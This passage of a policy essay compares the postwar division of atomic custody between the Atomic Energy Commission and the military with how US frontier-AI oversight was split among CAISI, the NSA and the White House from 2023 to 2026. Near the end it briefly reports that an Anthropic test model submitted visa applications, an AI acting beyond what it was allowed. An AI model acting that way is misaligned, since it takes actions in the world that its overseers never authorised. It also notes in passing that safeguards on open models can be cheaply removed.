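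Eisenhower ended this arrangement in February 1959 by transferring every dispersed weapon, whatever its size, to the military. The commission tried one last time to slow the process in 1961, when its acting chairman delayed a dispersal order that Eisenhower had signed four days before leaving office. The commission feared that moving more bombs to military bases was eroding civilian control. Roswell Gilpatrick, the deputy secretary of defense, told Kennedy he disagreed. Gilpatrick was a civilian who answered to an elected president, but his position did not keep the weapons in civilian custody, which was the commission's concern. Kennedy let most of the transfers go ahead but held back additional weapons meant for allied forces.

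By 1966 the commission had about 1,800 weapons left. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring them to the military, a move that would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

| Date | Change in custody | Share in military hands |
|---|---|---|
| January 1947 | The AEC takes over the stockpile | None |
| Summer 1950 | Non-nuclear parts go to Britain, Guam and a carrier | No complete weapons |
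| April 1951 | Truman releases the first cores, for Guam | A small number |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower releases cores to match parts already deployed | A few dozen of about 1,000 when he took office that January |
| December 1954 | Eisenhower approves wide dispersal | Military requests up to October covered about 45 percent |
| February 1959 | The military receives all dispersed weapons | About 82 percent |
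| 1960–61 | Eisenhower's last orders | More than 90 percent |
| 1966 | The AEC keeps about 1,800 weapons | About 94 percent |
| February 1967 | Johnson transfers the remainder | All |

The figures are incomplete. Wellerstein's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (2018), a guide to the department's document, describes it as heavily redacted, with many exact numbers missing. Its year-by-year table shows the size of the stockpile but not how the two agencies divided it. Still, the commission's 1961 paper gives a similar picture for the late 1950s, though the commission was on the other side of the dispute.

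No single decision reversed the settlement of 1946. Wellerstein attributes the gradual shift toward military control to the worsening Cold War, later commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal, and new weapons with sealed cores that could not be stored separately. He notes, however, that engineers could have designed these weapons to suit civilian custody if the government had cared enough.

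### Who decided how many bombs to build

The commission had promised to develop the peaceful uses of atomic energy, but the armed forces considered the supply of weapons inadequate and wanted producing more to be the first priority. The commission and the secretaries of war and the navy recorded this view in a draft production directive, which the commission approved in March 1947. For about two decades, military programs took most of the commission's budget. According to EBSCO, that budget rose fourfold between 1947 and 1952. By then the commission had more invested in plant and equipment than General Motors did.

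At first, planners projected the size of the stockpile from what the commission's plants could produce, because they had no agreed estimate of how many bombs a war would require. That changed in May 1949, when the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee sent the commission much larger requirements based on new target plans. Lilienthal thought they were arbitrary. Truman ordered a review through the National Security Council, and its draft recommended a substantial increase before he announced in September that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. Lilienthal complained that the commission had seen no evidence to justify the increase. He had hoped the review would give his agency and the State Department a say in how many weapons the country needed, but he found the Pentagon unwilling to let them into military planning.

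Truman also put this division of labor in writing in his 1952 decision on custody. The Department of Defense would state the number and types of weapons it needed, the commission would propose production rates that took account of its capacity, and the president would choose the program. The commission could say it was unable to build what the department requested, but it had little standing to dispute the country's need for it.

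Much of this pressure came through the Military Liaison Committee. Congress had given the committee a right of appeal, but it often got results by persuasion. In 1950 its chairman, Robert LeBaron, convinced the commissioners that they should ask Truman to let the military store bomb components in Britain. LeBaron was a civilian, as Carpenter had been, so the commission often heard the military's case for more control from a civilian. Forrestal had reorganized the committee in 1948 to put a civilian at its head, and Lilienthal had helped recruit Carpenter for the job.

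The military did not get all the weapons it requested. In congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin put the army's needs alone at 151,000 weapons, while Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw no reason for a major expansion of the commission's plants. In June 1958 the Joint Chiefs recommended a stockpile of between 51,000 and 73,000 warheads by 1968, but it had reached only about 30,000 by 1966. The Department of Defense's history gives some of the reasons, including slow production and presidents who limited deployments, but nothing in it suggests that the commission had regained a say in how many weapons were needed.

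### The hydrogen bomb

The commission's civilian advisers faced their greatest test in the months after the Soviet explosion, over whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Such a bomb, which draws much of its energy from fusing light atoms, could in principle be many times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. Commissioner Lewis Strauss wanted an all-out effort to build it, as did Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, two of the country's leading weapons scientists.

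The General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October 1949, and all eight members present opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. They doubted that anyone yet knew how to make the weapon work, and they feared the program would divert reactors from producing plutonium. Their main objection was moral, since they thought a bomb with no practical limit to its power would be useful chiefly for destroying large cities and their inhabitants. Six members thought the United States should never build one. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to tie an American renunciation to a similar pledge from other countries.

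The same report also recommended producing more fissionable material and developing smaller atomic weapons for the battlefield. Lilienthal and two other commissioners opposed an all-out program to build the hydrogen bomb, while Strauss and Dean supported one. The Joint Chiefs argued that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not.

Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. Lilienthal still had serious doubts, but the three recommended proceeding. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that he had directed the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. The commission built new plants to supply the program, set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, and tested its first thermonuclear device in late 1952.

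Truman, Acheson, Johnson, Strauss and Teller were all civilians, so this was not a military victory over civilians. Truman rejected the advice of the scientists whom Congress had placed closest to the commission, and the view of most of the commissioners. Civilian administration let the scientists and commissioners make their case before he decided, on a matter that the military might otherwise have argued alone. But it gave them no veto, and the commission then had to build the weapon that most of its members had opposed.

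### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Senator McMahon, who had written civilian control into the 1946 Act, was among the strongest supporters of the hydrogen bomb. He made his case from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the Act had created to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from either chamber could belong to the same party.

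The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to the floor, while most joint committees of Congress can only study a subject. It had its own expert staff, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully and currently informed, so members could intervene before the commission made a decision. In 1954 Congress placed the same duty on the Department of Defense and required agreements for military cooperation with other countries to go before the committee for 30 days. In 1958 it lengthened the wait to 60 days and allowed the two chambers to block an agreement by resolution, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, six years after Congress had abolished the committee.

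In the early years, the committee often wanted more bombs than the commission did. McMahon believed that atomic weapons were the cheapest way to match Soviet power, and his staff director, William Borden, pushed the same view even harder. Expansion also appealed to committee members because they would have to answer for any shortage of bombs if war came, but didn't have to find the uranium or run the reactors. Lilienthal wanted to see the military reasoning behind a request before he expanded production, while the committee was more likely to ask why the request had been so low. Secrecy helped the committee prevail because few other members of Congress knew enough to object. The committee kept pressing for production under both Democratic and Republican leadership.

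The committee also criticized the military. In February 1960 Representative Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, warned the House of an "erosion of civilian control", which he blamed partly on steady pressure from a "strong and entrenched military bloc". That December he returned from a tour of nuclear sites in Europe, where he had found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft ready to take off at short notice. The committee had learned of the new alert procedures only after they took effect. In its report, it doubted that the small American custodial teams at these sites met the legal ban on foreign possession of atomic weapons.

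The committee recommended fitting all American weapons in NATO Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The Kennedy administration adopted the idea, and by June 1965 a presidential directive called for these locks on nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands on the continent. The Department of Defense had won the contest over custody of the weapons but soon lost the one over control, and its own history suggests that the committee's report may have dealt "the decisive blow." The committee's members were elected civilians with full access to secrets and their own staff, and they issued the report when the commission had largely stopped opposing the department.

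### Two readings of the record

Several facts support the view that civilian administration was only nominal. Soldiers ran the storage sites while the commission still owned the bombs, and officers later held the largest weapons on its behalf. The armed forces stated how many bombs they needed, and the commission built as many as it could. Truman overrode the scientists on the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein recalls that supporters of the 1946 Act had feared that military control would bring an unthinking arms race, bypass democracy and make life unpleasant for scientists, and remarks with some sarcasm that civilian control prevented none of these.

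Defenders of the arrangement reply that it preserved the president's authority over the use of nuclear weapons, along with civilian research and the chance of a civilian industry. The evidence on presidential authority is strongest for the first few years. *Guarding the guardians*, a study of nuclear custody, describes the early system as "assertive" control, in which civilians physically kept the weapons from the military instead of trusting it to wait for orders. Until 1951 no air force commander could have dropped an atomic bomb unless the president first had the commission release the bomb's core. This remained true during the Berlin blockade, when many officers wanted the weapons close to the bombers. Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude in those years could have led to disaster, although nobody can test what would have happened under a different commission.

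The later record supports this reading less well. *The President and the Bomb* points out that the 1946 Act covered who would hold the weapons but not who could order their use. Presidents kept the authority to order their use after giving up civilian custody, so that authority can't have depended entirely on custody. They also loosened their control. In 1956 Eisenhower gave advance authorization to use nuclear weapons for US air defense, and the following year he issued directives that let commanders use them in certain other situations without asking him first. When Kennedy tightened control again, he relied on orders, communications and locks, and left most of the bombs where they were.

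Civilian research grew under the commission. It devoted Brookhaven, a national laboratory in New York, to peaceful uses and basic research, including medicine and radiation biology. Argonne, near Chicago, developed reactors for electricity, though also for submarines. The commission also paid for work at universities. But Groves had already committed money to both laboratories before the commission existed, so the army was less indifferent to research than its critics had feared. The commission added a lasting sponsor whose legal duties extended beyond weapons.

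The claim about industry also needs qualification. The 1946 Act kept private companies out of most of the field, and commercial nuclear power became possible only after Congress rewrote the law in 1954. The commission then both promoted and regulated the new industry, which contributed to the commission's break-up two decades later. Still, companies could deal with a civilian agency that had a duty to develop atomic power, and they would probably have waited longer under an agency devoted only to weapons.

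On weapons, the first reading seems too strong before 1951 and close to right after 1956. The commission's own 1961 paper dates the end of any concerted effort to defend civilian control to the spring of 1956. In both periods the outcome depended on the president. Truman backed Lilienthal in 1948 and bypassed Dean in 1951 under the same clause of the law.

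## How AI oversight was divided between Commerce, the NSA and the White House, 2023–2026

Presidents have divided AI oversight by executive order, memorandum and voluntary agreement, which are much easier to change than the statute Congress used in 1946 to divide atomic work between civilians and the military. In 2024 the Commerce Department was AI developers' main contact in the government. By the end of 2026 the NSA's director decided which models needed special handling, and the Director of National Intelligence coordinated policy.

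### The AI Safety Institute and the 2024 memorandum

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require companies training the largest models to submit reports that included their safety test results. Soon afterwards the department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The institute couldn't compel a company to hand over a model. Under Elizabeth Kelly, a technology adviser to Biden who later joined Anthropic, it worked on tests, definitions and voluntary safety standards, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

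In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. Late that year, however, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release and published a report on each.

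Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024, divided AI testing among agencies. Commerce's AI Safety Institute became the government's main contact for developers on voluntary testing. It would lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, would develop classified tests of whether a model could create or worsen cyber threats. The Energy Department, through the National Nuclear Security Administration, would test for nuclear and radiological dangers.

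The memorandum therefore split the testing mainly by secrecy and subject, but kept a single point of contact with the companies. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would take the finding and any recommendations to the developer. This gave the institute, a small civilian office, a part in the most important conversations with companies, even when another agency had gathered the evidence. Neither the institute nor the NSA gained the power to delay a model's release.

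Trump rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, but kept the institute. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI that June, his department still described it as the industry's main contact in the government for testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the broader emphasis shifted between the two administrations from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, to AI security, which includes protecting systems from cyberattacks. That shift made it easier to argue for a larger NSA role, though most testing of unreleased models still went through Commerce in 2025.

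### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Five developers were now giving it early access to their models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Reuters linked the agreements to the administration's July 2025 pledge to work with companies on vetting models for national security risks.

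The agreements allowed CAISI to evaluate the three companies' models before release and continue its research afterwards. Microsoft said its staff and government scientists would look for unexpected behavior and build shared datasets and methods for testing. The company already tested its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI offered additional "technical, scientific and national security expertise". The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, so CAISI was no longer limited to the unclassified side of the 2024 division.

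The announcement came a month after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed banks, utilities and governments. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organizations and briefed senior officials on what it could do. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House now wanted experts to advise it on a possible government review process for new models, a departure from its light-touch approach. A White House spokesperson dismissed talk of executive orders as speculation, but Trump signed one four weeks later.

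The Department of Defense was also gaining access to frontier models, as a customer. A week before CAISI's announcement, the department had reached agreements with seven AI companies to use their models on its classified networks. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the department over limits on military use of its models, was not among them.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Much of the June 2 order concerned defending computer systems. Section 2, as printed in the Federal Register, directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Department had no part in the clearinghouse.

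Section 3 of the order covers the models themselves. It gave three departments 60 days to build a testing process and a framework for working with developers: the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA's director) and Homeland Security (through CISA's director). They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), Kratsios, and the Commerce Department (through NIST's director). The order doesn't mention NIST anywhere else, and it doesn't mention CAISI at all. CAISI had agreements with five developers, but NIST, its parent agency, could only give its views on the new process.

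The first clause, 3(a), calls for a classified benchmarking process, a standard way to measure how well models carry out advanced cyber tasks. Officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The clause also calls for a threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, and assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Strictly, that phrase refers to the threshold, but it is reasonable to read it as also covering the designation of individual models, since the order assigns that decision to nobody else.

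Before making the determination, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, Kratsios, CISA's director and other representatives of the Department of Defense. The list omits the Commerce Department and the Treasury, so although NIST can comment on how the government measures models, the director has no duty to ask it where the threshold should be. The director can still choose to ask, and CAISI has more experience than most agencies in testing unreleased models.

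Under the voluntary framework set up by clause 3(b), a developer can first ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. The order does not name an office to receive that question, which in 2024 would have gone to the AI Safety Institute. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it under conditions that protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property. The developer and the government can then choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

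The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to those partners, with no minimum period. Because the partners get the model before the public does, the government may have it for more than a month before public release. If testers found something alarming, the framework would let them tell the company but not stop the release.

Clause 3(c) bars anyone from treating section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits to develop or release models. The bar applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order therefore did not stop the government from making Anthropic suspend access to a model that same month, outside the voluntary process. Section 5 also prevents developers from suing to enforce the order's terms, such as the 30-day limit.

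The Congressional Research Service notes that the order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new money, and that the Treasury had made no specific budget request for the clearinghouse. It also warns that developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Companies that did participate could face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. These criticisms are fair. The agencies could fix some of the problems when they designed the framework, but they couldn't make participation compulsory without another source of authority.

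### Memorandum 11 and the August testing program

On June 5 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which concerns the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The agencies must also ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable and operate within the law. ExecutiveGov describes an unnamed June directive, probably the same memorandum, that calls on these agencies to use several suppliers so that they don't depend too heavily on one company.

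The memorandum also directed the secretaries of defense and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to consult Kratsios and help industry protect data centers and advanced AI technology. This work could include joint testing and research, and the NSA would do its part through its AI Security Center. The Congressional Research Service lists nobody from Commerce among those responsible for the work.

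The AI Security Center therefore had several jobs involving the same companies. It was also the main source of technical expertise for a task force that General Rudd set up across the NSA and Cyber Command to study how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer was to lead the group, according to a Politico report relayed in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

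The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August. The Yeshiva World's *White House Plans Voluntary Security Testing Of Advanced AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration would ask leading companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to submit their most advanced models for cybersecurity tests. The tests would examine, among other things, whether a model could find vulnerabilities and penetrate outside networks. The new program was narrower than the 2024 memorandum, which had also covered biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. CAISI could still test for other dangers under its own agreements.

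Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, described his agency's aims more broadly at an event in Maryland on August 27. He said the NSA was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov linked those talks to both the testing program and the NSA's wish to acquire better AI for its own work, so his remark doesn't show that the NSA wanted to test every model before release. Kosiba did not confirm that any developer had given the agency an unreleased model, or that the program was fully running.

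CAISI kept some part in the program. Reuters reported in October that the center "plays a role" in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, but did not say how large a role. By then the White House also helped manage CAISI. The same report cited a senior Commerce Department official as saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center about six months earlier.

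### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which led to CAISI's latest change of name. He announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that, for now, the official term "super intelligence" covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, so the name suggests a more specific remit than the Force has.

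Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition; Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Department of Defense; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Carter also lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

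None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, and two, Clayton and Michael, hold posts in intelligence or defense. Clayton's background is in finance and law, and he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has pointed to how financial regulators worked out risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* His approach may therefore draw as much on financial supervision as on intelligence work.

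Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. This started a 120-day period, so its recommendations are due around February 12, 2027, though the charter allows the work to continue longer or move elsewhere. The report will go to the president and his chief of staff, and will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. Under the charter, the Force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

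At that meeting the members agreed to commission a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The study has three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton and Cairncross took charge of a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary safety pledge that six technology companies had signed in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, a Pentagon official, would build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of incidents involving frontier models.

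After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. But the members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, and nothing published when Trump created the Force gave it power to enforce the accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it had no lasting strategy authorized by Congress. The Force can still have considerable influence because its members run agencies that have their own powers, including the Federal Trade Commission.

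### Changes in November and December

On November 5 the Justice Department announced its own task force, which includes the FBI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. Its tasks are to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases and to advise on legislation; they do not include testing models.

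Two weeks later the White House replaced Cairncross, who had been implementing the June order, with Kirsten Davies, the Department of Defense's chief information officer. The change followed outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies caused by patches for flaws discovered with AI. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a person familiar with the decision told the Wall Street Journal that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job and that Davies had them.

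MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported that it was unclear whether Davies would keep her Pentagon post. Under the June order, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, among other officials, before deciding on covered frontier models. If Davies held both jobs, part of that consultation would be between two Pentagon officials, although Davies is a civilian and her new office is part of the White House.

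CAISI was in a weaker position by then. The Associated Press reported on November 8, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), that CAISI had no permanent leader and that NIST's head was also serving as CAISI's acting director.

The newest arrangements make the companies responsible for some of the checking. On December 3 members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord. Each company promised to have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor in place by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The outside auditors could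 examine systems that government testers never see, but the companies will choose and pay them.

The White House also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". So the government still publishes conclusions about AI risks when it chooses to, even though CAISI has stopped issuing its reports.

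### Who holds each function

As of December 2026, no agency has a general power to delay a frontier model's release because of its test results. The developer normally decides when to release it. The government's action against Anthropic in June relied on export controls instead.

| Function | Under the October 2024 memorandum | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified testing | AI Safety Institute, by agreement with developers | CAISI, by agreement with developers |
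| Classified cyber testing | NSA | NSA, CISA and the Treasury are responsible for the benchmark; the NSA has a key role in the voluntary program, and CAISI has some role |
| Nuclear testing | Energy Department | Executive Order 14409 does not reassign it |
| Designation of models for special handling | No equivalent category | The NSA's director, after consulting White House officials, CISA and others in the Department of Defense |
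| Contact with developers | AI Safety Institute | Divided among CAISI, the NSA, the White House and the Super Intelligence Force |
| Publication of results | AI Safety Institute published some reports | No regular publisher; officials may share classified assessments with developers and researchers |
| Decision to delay a release | The developer | The developer, unless the government can use another law, such as export controls |

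## Where the comparison with atomic energy holds and where it fails

The appeal to 1946 can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. In 1946 the United States put atomic energy under civilian administration.
2. That choice served the country better than the alternative would have.
3. Frontier AI resembles atomic energy in the respects that made the choice right.
4. Therefore the United States should put the oversight of frontier AI under civilian administration too.

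In the first premise, "civilian" has to describe the agency in charge, and read that way the premise is true. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned plants and made bombs, a much larger job than that of CAISI or the NSA, which examine products built by private companies. Section 7 of the 1946 Act, on licensing, is the part closest to AI oversight. It required anyone who wanted to use atomic energy commercially to get a license from the commission. Before licensing a new kind of use, the commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects, then wait until Congress had been in session for 90 days. It also had to refuse a license, or attach conditions, if the licensee's activities might help to create a monopoly.

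Testing the second premise requires comparing the AEC with the commission proposed in the War Department's May–Johnson bill, which was never created. James Erwin, of the advocacy group Americans for Tax Reform, called the AEC a cautionary tale in The Hill's *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*. He complains that it put weapons ahead of electricity, tested bombs within sight of Las Vegas and lied about it, and made islands near Bikini Atoll uninhabitable. These charges are evidence against the view that civilian agencies are careful or candid by nature, but they don't show that military officers would have done better. The May–Johnson bill also provided for a government monopoly, which is what Erwin mainly opposes. The AEC's record best supports the premise in the years before 1951, while civilians still held the cores of the bombs.

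The third premise needs an explanation of why civilian control was the right choice. In 1945 and 1946, its supporters argued that the army might neglect peaceful uses, that military secrecy would stifle research, and that soldiers should not have sole custody of the bombs. A difference between AI and atomic energy damages the argument only if it weakens one of these reasons. Even if all three apply to AI, the conclusion could still fail because of a problem that hardly arose in 1946, such as a civilian agency having too few specialists.

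### Public and private ownership

By 1946 the government already owned the atomic program. Congress told the president to transfer the Manhattan Project's weapons, plants, contracts, patents and technical data to the AEC, so the Act largely moved public property from one agency to another. Private owners of fissionable material were entitled to compensation.

Private companies build nearly all advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models that companies produced in 2023, against two from governments. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion, presumably in today's money, and investment in AI data centers at more than $400 billion. Participants thought private leadership limited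 the government's direct influence over how the technology develops.

Some writers would remove this difference by nationalizing part of the industry. In a 2023 Politico essay, republished by Portside as *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, former AI executive Charles Jennings proposed that the government take control of the most advanced models and put them under a "Humane AI Commission." He compared leaving the technology to the large companies with Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the two companies' founders set out to protect the public from corporate AI but ended up guarding their investors' interests.

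These proposals borrow public ownership from the atomic era more than civilian control. Jennings wants a commission run by AI experts to displace technology executives, not generals. Someone could accept his whole argument and still have no view on whether the NSA or the Commerce Department should test models.

The case against public ownership is also partly specific to AI. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* responds to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the large AI companies, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed acquiring shares in them. The institute, which favors free markets, expects companies with a government shareholder to compete for political favor. It says the administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open,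 and fears that officials could apply similar pressure to what AI models tell people, a concern that did not arise with uranium. This is a good reason to be wary of state ownership, but a much weaker objection to a small agency that tests models without owning them.

A third possibility is that the companies stay private while the government gains more access to their models and more influence over their release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* considers this the most likely course, because a takeover would raise hard questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution. The essay describes a gradual progression in the United States from reporting and evaluation, to conditions on deployment, to developing models inside classified programs. It treats outright nationalization as a last resort in a crisis.

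Private ownership changes what a civilian overseer could achieve. Before 1951 the AEC could keep bombs from the armed forces because it physically held the parts. If the president moved all testing of frontier models to CAISI, the companies would still hold the models, and the Department of Defense could still buy access. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the NSA was already using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The old worry about soldiers holding the weapon is therefore a weak argument for a civilian testing agency, which would have nothing to withhold from the military.

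The atomic program is also a model for combining public ownership with private skill. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide did much of the wartime work under federal supervision, and that the Energy Department still hires contractors to run its national laboratories. He thinks this arrangement protects sensitive information well. His argument depends more on the department's experience than on any likeness between uranium and software, which makes it fairly robust. But the laboratories' contractors work at government sites, whereas AI testers have to ask private companies for access.

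### The Act of 1954 as a rival model

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies recommend the approach Congress took when it rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954. The new law let companies develop nuclear technology commercially under a single federal regulator, the AEC. They argue that a country with a powerful rival and a disruptive new technology needs clear, centralized rules that encourage business. They credit the 1954 framework with helping America lead in civilian and military nuclear technology, safely, for generations.

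The 1954 Act suits AI better than the 1946 Act because it was written for a private industry. Its record is more disputed than de La Bruyère and Picarsic suggest. Erwin, who also wants to encourage business, blames the AEC's environmental record for discrediting nuclear energy by the 1970s. It would also be hard to persuade many of the AI industry's political supporters to accept the 1954 approach, since the AEC licensed private reactors and Trump's June 2026 order disclaims any licensing of AI models.

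Congress kept the civilian commission in place when it opened atomic energy to business in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It would have been odd to ask the armed forces to license electric utilities. Frontier AI companies sell to far more customers than those utilities did, so a defense agency would be at least as odd a regulator for them.

The 1954 Act might apply to some AI models directly, rather than only by analogy. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Act classifies certain information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone creates it, even someone who never saw a government document. In 1979 the government used this rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to publish an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge granted a preliminary injunction even though the writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public sources. Zhang and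 Henderson think a model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb could break the same rule. If someone could extract the explanation from an open-weight model, the weights might count as secret.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) is more cautious and places the Act among the "somewhat less promising" sources of legal power over AI. That seems right for oversight in general. The secrecy rule covers nuclear information and would not apply to a model whose main danger is its ability to break into computers, which was the June order's concern.

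A narrower bill avoids this problem by using nuclear specialists for nuclear questions. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced a bill that would have the Energy Department's laboratories test the most advanced models for nuclear dangers, such as revealing sensitive information or bypassing safeguards. The bill relies only on the laboratories' knowledge of nuclear weapons, which nobody is likely to dispute.

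### Counting uranium, chips and weights

The AEC could control atomic energy by controlling materials. Under the 1946 Act, anyone who transferred more than a small amount of uranium or thorium after it left the ground needed a license. The commission could give enriched uranium or plutonium to researchers, but never enough for one applicant to build a bomb. That rule made sense because physicists knew roughly how much material a bomb required.

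Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissionable material. Klyman and Piliero think the two technologies are more different than alike, but they accept this similarity because companies need large numbers of specialized chips to train and run advanced models, and because the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power in 2024. The supply chain is also narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

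Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), doubt that control over chips is enough for nuclear-style control of AI. They point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia's chips into China, expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and note that better algorithms let developers get more out of the same hardware. Better algorithms are the biggest problem for any quota modeled on the 1946 Act. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a fixed minimum number of chips for a dangerous model, and any number a regulator chose would soon be out of date. A government can count the chips in large data centers, but the count gives only a rough idea of what their owners can do.

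Weights are harder to track than chips. If someone steals plutonium, the next inventory will show that some is missing, but a thief who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place. A company can guard weights that it keeps private, but it cannot take them back once it publishes them. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that people could freely download many models only a generation behind the best, and that further training could cheaply remove the safeguards.

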